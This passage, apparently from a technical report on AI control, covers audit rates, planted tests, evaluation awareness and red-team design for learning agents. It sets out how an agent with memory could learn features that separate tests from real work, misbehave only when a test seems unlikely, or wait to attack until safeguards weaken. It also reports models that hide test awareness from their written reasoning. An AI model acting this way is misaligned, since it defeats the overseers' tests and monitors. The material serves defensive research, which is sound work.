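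The agent gains nothing from knowing these probabilities. Blocki and colleagues consider this essential, because an audit rule should work even if the attacker has read it. An agent could search for tasks with lower audit rates, as discussed in the previous section, but unequal rates are safe if the company has set them so that no task is worth attacking. This depends on the company correctly judging what the agent would gain from each attack.

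Auditors also have different skills. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each check only certain targets. A company might have 20 audits a month, only 5 of them by people who understand cryptography. If the agent does 400 cryptography tasks that month, at most 1.25% of them can get a competent audit, however the company uses the other 15 audits.

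### Unknown opponents and changing policies

Das and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a company gains no advantage by changing its audit rates in response to what agents report instead of fixing them in advance. The result holds when the company pays for each audit instead of having a fixed budget, penalties don't grow proportionally faster than the payments agents claim, and each agent is too small to affect the overall pattern of reports.

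The theorem holds because, whatever rule the company uses, the agents end up facing some particular set of audit rates, which the company could have announced from the start. But the last condition is doubtful for AI agents. If thousands of copies share a memory, one lesson can change the whole pattern of reports, and in that case the theorem doesn't show whether responding to the pattern would help.

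Das and colleagues also consider an auditor who doesn't know how many people of each type are in the population, which can change every round. Their method applies exponential weights, described in the previous section, to a limited list of policies. Its average regret approaches zero, and the guaranteed upper bound on that average halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples.

This is more useful when the mixture of opponents is unknown than when an opponent's aims are unknown, because the auditor still has to know the payments and penalties. The guarantee also assumes that the people in each round respond only to that round's policy, so it doesn't cover an agent that accepts a loss now to mislead the auditor later.

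### How people behave after a tax audit

Nobody has good data on how AI agents respond to audits, but economists have spent decades studying how taxpayers do. Taxpayers also face repeated inspections, see some of the results and can adjust what they report next time.

The simplest economic theory predicts that taxpayers will behave much the same after an audit. If they already know the audit rate and the penalty, they learn nothing from the audit, although paying a fine may make them more cautious. In laboratory experiments, however, people have often reported less of their income just after an audit. Economists call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers in the First World War who sheltered in bomb craters because they thought another bomb was unlikely to land in the same place.

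In *Tax Compliance After An Audit*, Kasper and Rablen (2022) tested possible causes with 273 people in Vienna. In each of 25 or 30 rounds, participants received an income and chose how much of it to report. The tax rate was 25%, and the fine for evasion was twice the unpaid tax. Each participant played under one of three audit rules.

| Audit rule | Change in share of income reported after an audit |
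|---|---|
| Random 10%, which participants knew | −13.2 percentage points |
| Random, at an unknown rate between 5% and 15% | −2.8 points (not clearly different from zero) |
| The 10% who reported least | +19.2 points |

Just after being audited, people who knew the audit rate was 10% lowered their estimate of the chance of another audit by an average of 4.3 percentage points. They did this even though the experimenters reminded them of the rate in every round and paid them for accurate answers. When auditors chose the lowest reporters, people learned that others were reporting more than they were, and they raised their own reports.

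The size of the fall is uncertain, partly because someone who has just reported everything can't increase what they report. After Kasper and Rablen corrected for such limits, the change under the known rate became a rise of 7.3 points. This correction may go too far because it removes people at their most honest from the rounds after audits and people at their least honest from the other rounds. Ordinary variation in honesty could therefore make audits look more effective than they are.

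Kasper and Alm found no bomb-crater effect in another laboratory experiment that compared audited people with unaudited ones. Reporting varied widely from round to round in both groups, so the audits may not have caused some of the falls in earlier experiments.

Field studies mostly find that audits increase reported tax. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019) studied more than 53,000 British tax returns that the authorities selected at random for audit between 1998 and 2009. It compared the taxpayers' later returns with those of people the authorities could have selected but didn't. Reported tax stayed higher for at least five years, and the extra tax over those years was 1.5 times what the audits recovered. The published version (Advani and colleagues, 2023) attributes 60% to 65% of the total revenue to changed reporting.

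Only people whose returns contained errors changed their behaviour. The effect also faded faster for types of income that vary from year to year. Advani and colleagues conclude that audits worked mainly by giving the tax authority information. Once it knew a person's true income, that person could no longer report much less without arousing suspicion. *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?* reports a similar pattern from random audits in Norway. People found to have made errors reported more accurately for the next six years, even without a fine.

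The response also depends on how much people can hide. *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers* cites American research in which audits raised reported wages by 0.4% over three years and self-employment income by 7.5%. Employers report wages to the tax authority, but self-employment income often has no such record.

A weak audit can have the opposite effect. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) examined about 380,000 self-employed Americans. Over 3,000 had a face-to-face audit of their 2014 tax return and almost 14,000 had one by mail. The researchers compared them with unaudited people matched on more than 200 characteristics. "Early" audits in the table began before the person filed the next year's return.

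| Type of audit | Change in reported tax afterwards |
|---|---|
| Early, face to face | +42% on average over two years |
| Late, face to face | +21% |
| Early, by mail | −3% in the first year, −6% in the second |
| Late, by mail | +26% in the first year |

Mail audits are much cheaper, averaging $564, compared with $6,418 for a face-to-face audit. They are also narrower, and most people who had one later said in a survey that they had never been audited. People may have learned from this that the authority was easy to fool, but that doesn't explain why late mail audits worked. Beer and colleagues don't know the reason for the difference. These audits also weren't random, so the matching may have missed something that affected both the choice of audit and later reporting.

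### What tax audits suggest about AI agents

The British results suggest that a company may gain more from what it learns in an audit than from deterring the agent. If auditors discover how an agent hides a defect, they can adjust the monitor to look for that method, even if the risk of being caught doesn't deter the agent. This benefit may not last as long as it did with taxpayers, because an agent could change its method faster than most people change their income.

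The bomb-crater effect is a mistake when audits are drawn independently, because an agent that became careless after one audit would face the same chance of another. But if the company avoided auditing the same agent twice in a row, perhaps to spread its checks more evenly, the agent would be right to think it was safe right after an audit.

A company could look for these effects by comparing an agent's work after audited tasks with its work after unaudited ones. Choosing which tasks to audit at random would make the comparison fair, but only if the agents kept separate memories. If they shared a memory, agents whose tasks weren't audited would also know the audit results.

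Measuring the outcome would also be difficult, because only 2% of the tasks that follow an audit would themselves be audited. Advani and colleagues had a similar problem in Britain, where the tax authorities audited too few people a second time to show whether they had become more honest. The researchers could measure only how much tax people reported. A company would likewise have to rely on its monitor's scores.

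### When a larger budget is enough

The table shows how many audits the coding agent's company would need each month for different aims. The figures for deterrence assume that auditors recognise 95% of harmful work.

| Aim | Audits out of 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| 95% chance of opening one particular harmful task | 950 |
| 95% chance of opening at least one of 50 harmful tasks | 58 |
| Estimate one share to within 10 points, choosing tasks after the month ends | 185 |
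| Estimate one share to within 10 points, if the agent sees each choice | 738 in the final sample |
| Deter an act worth 1% of the penalty | 11 |
| Deter an act worth 10% of the penalty | 106 |
| Deter an act if the agent doesn't mind being caught | No number is enough |

Random selection is enough to prevent an agent from using what it knows about past audits to change its chance of being selected. When the goal is an estimate, keeping the audits secret or delaying the draw can avoid most of the extra audits that an agent's reactions would otherwise require. Secrecy is less suitable for deterrence, because audits can't deter an agent that doesn't know about them. The company can instead make clear that it will keep to its announced audit rate while hiding which tasks it will check.

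A company needs more audits if the agent does more work, if the agent's possible gains increase, or if auditors become worse at recognising harm. The company can detect a decline in its auditors only by checking them, so it may want to use some of the audits for planted tests. Searching the results for unexpected patterns while the agent watches also requires a larger sample than answering one question chosen in advance.

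No realistic number of random audits is enough to guard against a single catastrophic act. Even if people checked every task and recognized 95% of attacks, they would miss one in 20. An audit after the act may also come too late to prevent the damage. For actions this dangerous, the company has to require approval beforehand or deny the agent the access it would need.

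## Planted tests and a model that remembers

Audits show only how an agent handled the opportunities in its real work, and opportunities for serious harm may be rare. Suppose the coding agent gets one good chance a month to sabotage something. Auditors who check 2% of its tasks would see what it did with such a chance about once every four years. To find out sooner, a company can place made-up cases, called planted tests or honeypots, among the agent's real work.

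### What a planted test measures

Planted tests measure how often an agent does something harmful when it gets a made-up opportunity. If the agent behaves well in 60 such tests, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 5% on its rate of harm for opportunities of that kind. This bound applies to real opportunities only if the agent treats planted opportunities the same way as real ones.

Ivanov, a researcher who builds such tests, points out that they can work even if the model always suspects a test, provided it can't tell tests from real work. If it puts the chance of a test at 30% in every case, its suspicion affects tests and real work equally, so the test results still apply to both. If it puts the chance at 60% for tests and 5% for real work, the results may show only how it behaves in tests.

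### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. Researchers can easily count how often a model says so, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the count can be badly misleading. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, when the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor had identified 72% and mentioned it in 11%, so the rate of mentions fell by about four-fifths even though recognition rose.

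Stated awareness also varies a lot between versions. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found it in 43% of samples from a checkpoint of GPT-5.5 and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol. Training may partly explain why models don't state their awareness. Anthropic accidentally trained two models, Mythos and Opus 4.7, in a way that put pressure on their written reasoning, and *Where we are on evaluation awareness* suggests that the models may have learned to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor.

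Models could already often recognize tests in 2025. Needham and colleagues had nine models sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' transcripts, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. All the models guessed "test" too often. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models are better at noticing inconsistencies in made-up environments, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra did, according to its system card, quoted in TheZvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

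### Worse behaviour in tests than in real use

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they tested behaved worse when they recognised a test. They gave agents long tasks in which the agents came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide what to do, and compared the results with similar decisions in real use.

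According to the news site Infobae, which reported the study's figures, the real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models complied with warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test than in real use. Their output included statements that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

Overall, 46.1% of attempts succeeded, but the rate depended heavily on what the model thought the test was for. It was 61.3% when the model correctly inferred that it should respect warnings. It fell to 22.8% when the model guessed that it should resist malicious instructions hidden in its material, presumably because the warning then looked like one of those instructions.

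A model's guess might reflect what it was going to do anyway, so Hsu and Arnesen also tried telling the agent the objective. Stating the correct objective and stating an incorrect one shifted success substantially in opposite directions, while telling the agent only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. According to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, Google DeepMind researchers found something similar with Gemini, which acted unethically more often when it took a made-up scenario for a puzzle or a hacking game.

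The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, so part of the gap may be due to the real warnings being easier to follow. The study is also weak evidence about a model with bad intentions. An honest agent can fail a test of warnings by misunderstanding it, but an agent hiding sabotage only has to guess that it should behave well, which is usually easier. Other research gives mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing this had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

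A gap in either direction makes a safety estimate wrong, and a company can't correct for it by a fixed amount if the gap ranges from 10 to 37 points across six models. The test was still useful for comparing models. OpenAI reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use.

### What memory adds

To recognise a test, an agent without memory can use only the case in front of it and what it learned in training, while an agent with memory can also compare the case with earlier ones.

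A model that remembers its past cases may be able to work out which were tests, because real work tends to have later consequences and planted cases usually don't. After a few weeks, a model with good records could sort its past cases into likely tests and likely real work, then look for features that are more common in one group.

Weak features are enough to change its estimate considerably. Suppose 10% of cases are tests, so the odds of a test are 1 to 9. If the agent notices a feature that is twice as common in tests as in real work, the odds double:

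$$\frac{1}{9} \times 2 = \frac{2}{9}, \qquad P(\text{test}) = \frac{2}{2+9} \approx 18\%.$$

Three independent features of this kind double the odds three times:

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 2^3 = \frac{8}{9}, \qquad P(\text{test}) = \frac{8}{8+9} \approx 47\%.$$

If the features tend to occur together, the agent learns less from the second and third.

The agent doesn't have to be sure it is being tested before it changes its behaviour. If it would lose five times as much by failing a test as it would gain from real sabotage, it does best to attack when the chance of a test is 10% and hold back when the chance is 18%. One weak feature that raises its estimate by that much would therefore be enough for it to pass the test.

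The agent can also use the absence of these features. Suppose each of the three appears independently in 40% of tests and 20% of real cases. About 51% of real cases then have none of them, compared with 22% of tests. If the agent misbehaved only in cases with none of the features, it would misbehave less than half as often in tests as in real work, and the company would underestimate the problem by more than a factor of two.

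Learning one such feature needn't take long. In about a week, the coding agent would handle 25 tests and 225 real cases. If it knew which were which, the difference between 40% and 20% would be roughly two standard errors, about the usual threshold for statistical significance. In practice the agent would have to guess which cases were tests, and if it looked at many features, some would seem informative by chance. None of the studies above shows a deployed agent learning a feature this way.

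Planting fewer tests makes each one harder to recognise. If only 1% of cases are tests, the same three features raise the probability that a case is a test to 7.5% instead of 47%. But the company would then run only ten tests a month and need six months to collect 60.

Memory also makes a convincing test harder to write, because the test has to fit everything the agent remembers. A company could invent a long history to support the test, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests this would probably not be enough. Months of work leave chains of cause and effect, which are much harder to fake than many notes.

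### How a test can train the model

If the agent fails a planted test and the company corrects it, the agent learns from the test. If the company says nothing, the agent may learn to recognise planted tests by their lack of consequences. A company that tests the agent during deployment has to accept one of these problems.

A correction might teach the agent to avoid harm in general, or only in cases that look like the test. Its results on the next test would improve either way. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found this problem in OpenAI's model o3. One of their made-up scenarios tempts a model to falsify a log. Between an earlier stage of o3's training and its release, the rate of misaligned actions in this scenario fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and the share of samples with written reasoning about graders or oversight fell from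 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to leave graders and oversight out of its written reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell which had happened.

The same can happen over a series of versions. Developers turn misbehaviour they catch in real use into tests, then try to improve scores on those tests. Misbehaviour that nobody catches never becomes a test, so this process can favour models whose behaviour depends on who is watching.

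### Tests on people who remember

Airports have long tested security screeners who remember earlier tests. Many use software that adds images of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of passengers' belongings. Under EU rules, screeners who miss too many of these images must have further training and pass an exam before they return to screening. Their role is closer to that of a company's auditors, tested with planted attacks, than to that of its agent, but they can also learn what a test looks like.

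Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, either because the object's position looked artificial or because no terrorist would have put it there. Screeners at the airport detected 88% of planted images. Even if they detected every unrealistic one, they would still have detected about 82% of the others, since $(0.88-0.34)/0.66 \approx 0.82$, so the visibly unrealistic images raised the detection rate by at most about six points. There may also be flaws that screeners notice but can't name, and real bombs may be harder to find than any planted image.

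Riz à Porta and colleagues expect the score to overstate how many real threats screeners would find. They still consider it suitable for comparing screeners, because those who do better on planted images also do better in a certification exam. OpenAI's warning test also produced an unreliable rate but a useful ranking.

Screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the software put the object among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it put the object in a bag. A company might likewise find it easier to hide a planted case in complicated work than in a simple task. Riz à Porta and colleagues still recommend planting some objects in trays, because screeners might otherwise pay less attention to trays. Auditors could also become careless about simple tasks if they learned that planted attacks never appeared in them.

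Phishing drills, in which an employer sends its own staff fake scam emails, are more like tests of an agent, because they show how the person being tested would act. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* describes an eight-month randomized trial of training with 19,500 employees of the university's health system. Training reduced failures by just 1.7%, according to Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short*, and SC Magazine UK's *Research* reports that click rates didn't improve over ten campaigns. Fifty-six percent of the employees clicked on at least one malicious link.

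These drills taught people very little, perhaps because few of them paid attention. Three-quarters spent a minute or less on the training material, and a third closed the page immediately. That is disappointing for an employer, but it also suggests that the drills didn't wear out quickly as tests. (The ten campaigns used different emails, so a change in difficulty could have hidden some learning.)

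An AI agent is unlikely to be so inattentive. Software can load the agent's notes at the start of every session, and in the bank experiment even right-or-wrong feedback improved later results. The phishing trial is therefore poor evidence that a company can repeatedly test a learning agent without teaching it anything.

### Testing a copy and discarding it

Nobody can duplicate an airport screener, test the duplicate and erase it, but a company can do this with software:

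1. Save the agent's current state, including its memory, its weights if they have changed, and anything else it relies on, such as the company's code.
2. Start a copy from that state in isolated surroundings, where it can't affect real systems.
3. Give the copy a planted case and record what it does.
4. Delete the copy, and keep the result out of any notes or training data that could reach the working agent.

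When a planted test runs on a copy of the agent, the working agent never encounters the test, so it can't learn from it or compare it with later ones. The copy has a convincing history because its memories come from real work. For an agent with fixed weights and a text memory, making the copy may take little more than duplicating some files.

Copying also lets a company run many tests on an agent in the same state. The company can start 300 copies, give each one a different planted case and, if all of them behave well, estimate that the rate of harm in that state is at most about 1%. If it ran the 300 tests on the working agent instead, the agent could change during testing, so the results might describe a mixture of states.

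An agent might learn from its training data that companies run test copies from the same memory as a live session. If a company runs 300 test copies for every live session, almost every session that starts from a given memory is a test, so the agent would be right to suspect a test every time. That suspicion doesn't spoil the results, because the agent can't behave differently in live sessions if nothing in a session shows whether it is live.

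### What copying doesn't solve

A copy can still recognise a test from the case itself. The closest existing practice to testing a copy shows how far developers can reduce this recognition. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, kept everything up to a certain message and had a model write the next reply. They then had GPT-5.2 judge whether its own conversations came from tests or real use. The table also shows how often its reasoning revealed awareness that its alignment was being tested, and how often it reasoned about grading or oversight.

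| | Made-up tests | Replayed conversations | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.12% | 5.38% |
| Revealed awareness of an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.007% | 0.018% |
| Reasoned about grading or oversight | 0.8–76% | 0.076% | 0.12% |

GPT-5.2 labelled replays as tests about as often as it did real conversations, so its judgments didn't distinguish the two. But a replay repeats ordinary work, which rarely offers a chance to do serious harm. When a company adds such a chance, the case may look like a test again. The models in Hsu and Arnesen's study said they were being tested in up to 23.5% of real cases involving a warning or restriction, compared with 0.018% in ordinary ChatGPT use. The models and methods differed, but an opportunity to misbehave may look suspicious even when it is real.

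Convincing test environments also take a lot of work to build. An agent may use tools hundreds of times during one task, and the tools have to respond as the real ones would. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 simulate those responses for about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions. Another instance of GPT-5.4 compared the real and simulated endings of a session and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator also had the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Outside testers would rarely have all of these, and a more capable agent might notice flaws that GPT-5.4 missed.

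Small differences between a test environment and the real one can greatly change how a model behaves. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but after release the rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real one, and estimate that without those differences their predictions would have been off by at most a factor of about 2.5.

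The company can also alter the copy, since it will delete the copy anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that researchers trained to write code in one style during tests and another in real use. When they changed its internal activity to make a test seem more like real use, the model used the test style less often. This is encouraging, but the style was harmless and deliberately trained, so a model that had learned to hide sabotage might respond differently.

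The tests also have to be repeated as the agent's memory changes. Running 300 copies every day would require about 9,000 planted cases a month, nine times the coding agent's real workload. Running 60 copies once a week would require only about 260 a month, but each set could support a limit no lower than 5%, and the agent could change between sets. One-session tests would also miss a plan that depends on waiting several weeks.

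### When a test set is worn out

Discarding the copies keeps a test set from becoming less useful because the agent remembers it. The set can still become less useful if a more capable model replaces the agent, if the tests end up in the training data, or if the company keeps adjusting the agent until it passes, since those adjustments may work only on the cases in the set.

Whether a model says it is being tested is a poor sign of whether it has learned to recognise planted tests, as the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A company can instead test a copy of the agent by showing it pairs of cases, one planted and one real, and asking which is real. If the copy chooses correctly 60% of the time, about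 200 pairs would give the company an 80% chance of detecting that it does better than guessing. If the copy does well only when it has its memory, the agent probably learned to recognise the tests from its work. If the original model does equally well, the cases were recognisable from the start.

An untrusted model might deliberately answer these questions badly. Even an honest model's answers can depend on a question's wording, so *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* tried 162 versions. A company should therefore also test how copies behave. It could ask people who haven't seen the old tests to write new ones of the same kind and difficulty, then give both sets to copies in the same state. If the copies pass 98 of 100 old tests and 85 of 100 new ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the company should stop using the old set to estimate rates of harm.

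New tests may share a flaw with the old ones, so test results also need to be compared with the agent's behaviour in real use. OpenAI says it has to do this continually. Serious sabotage is too rare and too easy to miss for this comparison, but the company can compare minor behaviour that auditors recognise reliably, such as whether the agent respects warnings. It should decide in advance how large a difference between tests and real use it will accept, because it will be reluctant to discard tests that its agent is passing.

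## Simulating a learning attacker in red-team exercises

Planted tests show whether the deployed agent attacks when it gets the chance, while a red team measures how often an attack would succeed. The people who wrote the 200 attack transcripts behind the coding agent's 85.5% catch rate had learned nothing from this company's auditors, so that figure describes an attacker on its first day. (In the inspection games, this would be an oblivious adversary.)

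The red team has to learn during the exercise for the estimate to cover an agent that learns. The exercise therefore simulates a deployment, in which an attacker, usually a capable model instructed to cause harm, works through hundreds of tasks in order and decides when to attack. The company's usual monitor, audits and restrictions stay in place throughout.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs five things, and the estimate covers less if any of them is missing:

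1. Memory between episodes. Without it, the estimate covers only attacks that begin and end within one task.
2. The feedback that the deployed model would see, such as blocked commands and reviewers' corrections. Without it, the estimate leaves out an agent that has learned which attacks get through.
3. Enough rounds to learn from. A short exercise covers only the start of the deployment.
4. A goal that spans the whole deployment. If researchers score each task separately, the attacker has no reason to hold back now in order to do better later, so the estimate leaves out a patient agent.
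5. Training between rounds, if the deployed model's weights change. Without it, the estimate covers only what an agent can learn from its notes and context.

How much an attacker learns also depends on the kind of memory it has. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems with and without memory on sequences of related tasks, and measured how much of the possible improvement each system achieved through experience. GPT-5.4 achieved 20.1% of the possible improvement with its full history in context, but only 7.8% with a notepad it wrote itself. An attacker with a notepad could therefore learn much less than a deployed agent that keeps its full history, even if both run on the same model.

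A red-team exercise should vary feedback and the number of attempts separately, because their effects are easy to confuse. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), agents worked through sequences of professional assignments. When agents that failed could read a diagnosis and submit again, completion rose by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 set-ups. Some of that gain may come from the second attempt alone.

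The timing of feedback affects how long the exercise has to be. The coding agent does about 230 tasks a week, so if audit results take a week to reach it, a 200-task exercise would end before the first result arrived. Even if results arrived immediately, a 2% audit rate would produce only about four of them in 200 tasks.

*GPT-Red* (2026) reports that measured attack success rises with the number of tries allowed, and that a trained attacker does better than a prompted one with the same number of tries. A short exercise can also rank attackers in the wrong order. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained one attacker against a fixed defender and another against a defender that was also learning, then tested both against the same untrained defender. After 12 training iterations, the first attacker succeeded in 61% of its attacks and the second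 in 50%. After 24, the figures were 67% and 84%. Tava ran each condition only once, so the reversal may be due to chance.

An attacker's goal can affect when it attacks and how likely it is to succeed. Suppose the safeguards catch 90% of attacks at first, but only 50% after the agent has done 100 harmless tasks and seen how reviewers respond. The company shuts the agent down the first time it catches an attack. An attacker that wants to succeed in each task attacks immediately, and its first attack succeeds 10% of the time. An attacker that needs only one success during the whole deployment waits, and succeeds 50% of the time.

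If the deployed model's weights change, researchers also have to decide what to reward during the attacker's training. Composer learns from signals such as how users respond to its edits, whereas Tava rewarded attackers only for successful attacks, which teaches them about the safeguards much more directly. Researchers would match a real deployment most closely by letting the attacker do its work and then training it with the deployment's own reward.

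Training can also narrow an attacker's search. In the last four training iterations of both these attackers, at least 80% of the attacks began with the same four words. An attacker like this may test one weakness thoroughly and never find another. A company therefore needs several separately trained attackers and some that it hasn't trained.

### Matching the attacker to the deployed model

The attacker should learn in the same way as the model it represents.

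| How the deployed model learns | What the attacker keeps | Training between rounds | What one run covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Nothing | No | One task |
| In context | The transcript of its session | No | One session, however many tasks it includes |
| From readable notes | Notes in the same memory system, with the same size limits, filters and readers | No | Many sessions |
| Through its weights | Updated weights, plus any notes the real model keeps | Yes, as often as in deployment | Many updates |

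Suppose a company keeps its model's weights fixed and has people read the model's notes. If the red team trains its attacker's weights, the attacker can carry lessons forward without writing them down. The exercise then doesn't measure the benefit of reading the notes, which may be one of the company's best safeguards.

Red-teamers who simulate learning by giving the attacker notes can also underestimate the threat. The attacker can look up exactly what an auditor previously objected to, but it may not acquire a skill that takes thousands of small weight updates to learn. Safeguards that stop this attacker may therefore fail against a model whose weights change.

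### When the attacker gets too much help

Researchers often won't know what the deployed model can remember or see, so they may choose to give the attacker more memory and information than they expect the model to have. If the attacker still fails, the company can be more confident in its safeguards, because the deployed model has less of both. But if the attacker succeeds, the company may abandon a safeguard that would have been good enough against the deployed model.

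In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) similarly argues that a testing method can't distinguish safe models from unsafe ones if it produces harmful behaviour from both equally often. The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. Suppose a red team beats inadequate safeguards 90% of the time. If it beats adequate ones 85% of the time, a win multiplies the odds that a safeguard is inadequate by only 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. If it beats adequate ones just 10% of the time, a win multiplies those odds by nine.

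If a safeguard fails against a generously equipped attacker, the company can repeat the exercise and give the attacker less help. If the attacker wins when its weights are trained but not when it has only notes, the safeguard may be adequate for the current model, and the company has a reason not to start updating that model's weights.

More help doesn't always make an attacker stronger. Asawa and colleagues found that memory often made systems worse because they drew false general lessons or relied on outdated ones. Training can also narrow an attacker's search, as it did in Tava's experiment. So researchers should also run the simpler attackers instead of assuming that the one with the most help is the strongest.

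Researchers also need to check that the attacker can learn at all. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means trying the method on a model known to have the relevant ability. For a learning attacker, researchers could build a deliberately flawed safeguard whose weakness can be found only by comparing many episodes. The attackers' failure against the real safeguard is informative if they find the flaw in 27 of 30 runs, but not if they find it in only three. This check could still be misleading if the model playing the attacker tried hard against the flawed safeguard and held back against the real one.

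### Trajectory sandboxes

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a more general tool for studying systems that learn, called a trajectory elicitation sandbox. It runs many copies of a system through long series of sessions in parallel. Tasks can come from a script, from simulated users who react to what the system does, or from the system's own choices. Feedback can come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflection.

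At regular intervals, the sandbox pauses the system's learning and tests its abilities and tendencies. The pause matters because a system can learn from repeated tests, as Chan warns in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026).

Pacchiardi and colleagues would use the records from these runs to train predictive monitors. Such a monitor would use a deployed system's current state and upcoming work to forecast how its behaviour will change. If the monitor forecast a change for the worse, the company could intervene before it happened.

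In a control exercise, the system in the sandbox would be the attacker. At each pause, researchers could instruct temporary copies of it to attack immediately and record how many of the attacks the safeguards caught. This would show how the catch rate changes as the attacker gains experience, even if the original was still waiting for a good moment to attack.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) questioned temporary copies of models at various points in 57 real coding sessions. They measured whether the models kept their usual assistant-like manner, not whether they became harmful. Changes had often appeared by the first measurement and didn't build up steadily afterwards. Researchers running red-team exercises should therefore schedule some of their pauses for questioning early.

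*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a working sandbox for agents that learn without weight changes. A simulated personal assistant does everyday tasks and can revise its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then stop it from learning and compare it with a copy that never learned. The assistant sees whether it completed its tasks but never its safety scores. Red teams should limit feedback in the same way, letting an attacker learn that an attack succeeded only if the deployed agent could have found out.

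In the final tests, the agents that had learned failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and the agents that hadn't learned failed none. But the researchers had searched for tests with this pattern. Across all the versions they tried, the agents that had learned failed 32% of the time and the others failed 24% of the time, and even that difference may be exaggerated because the researchers were looking for it. A search like this can prove that a failure is possible, but to estimate how often attacks succeed, a red team has to count every run, including those in which the attacker achieved nothing.

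Linked episodes can also lead researchers to count one success several times. If an attacker plants a flaw in task 40, the flaw may still be there in task 41. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) handles a similar problem by counting a success only if the required change happens during that episode. In 9,940 episodes, this rule excluded 22 cases in which the change had happened before the episode began.

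### Small differences in experience

Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that a sandbox may be a poor guide to a particular deployment. Two copies that start almost identically may become very different, as the weather does. If small differences grow exponentially at a rate $\Lambda$ per step, a difference of size $\delta$ reaches size one after about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\Lambda}$$

steps. The rate $\Lambda$ is called a Lyapunov exponent. Suppose differences grow by 10% per episode, so $\Lambda = \ln 1.1 \approx 0.095$. A difference of one millionth then reaches size one after about 145 episodes. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 72 episodes.

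Nobody knows whether deployed agents behave like this. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that researchers haven't measured this exponent for text generation. *Chaos in reason* (2026) offers qualitative evidence. After a tiny disturbance, a model produced the same words for a while, although its internal state was slightly different. Eventually it produced a different word, and its reasoning quickly diverged.

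A single pair of diverging runs can demonstrate this sensitivity, but no number of runs that stay similar can rule it out in situations the sandbox never reached. Runs can also settle into different long-term patterns, and a sandbox may never reach the harmful ones.

Sensitivity to small changes is a bigger problem for predictive monitors than for safety estimates, because a monitor has to forecast what one particular agent will do, while a safety estimate only measures how often deployments go wrong. Researchers can estimate this frequency by running many simulated deployments with small variations, such as a different order of tasks. The result applies only to deployments like the simulated ones, so it can't replace a limit that holds after every possible history.

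### Why the run is the unit of evidence

Suppose a red team completes 30 runs of 200 episodes each. The 6,000 episodes aren't independent pieces of evidence, because an attacker that discovers a weakness in episode 20 of a run may exploit it in the remaining 180. Kaur therefore counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts. A second trial has to start with nothing carried over from the first.

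The design effect measures how much information is lost when observations come in groups. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's work on surveys in 1965. If each group has $m$ observations and the correlation within groups is $\rho$, the design effect is

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

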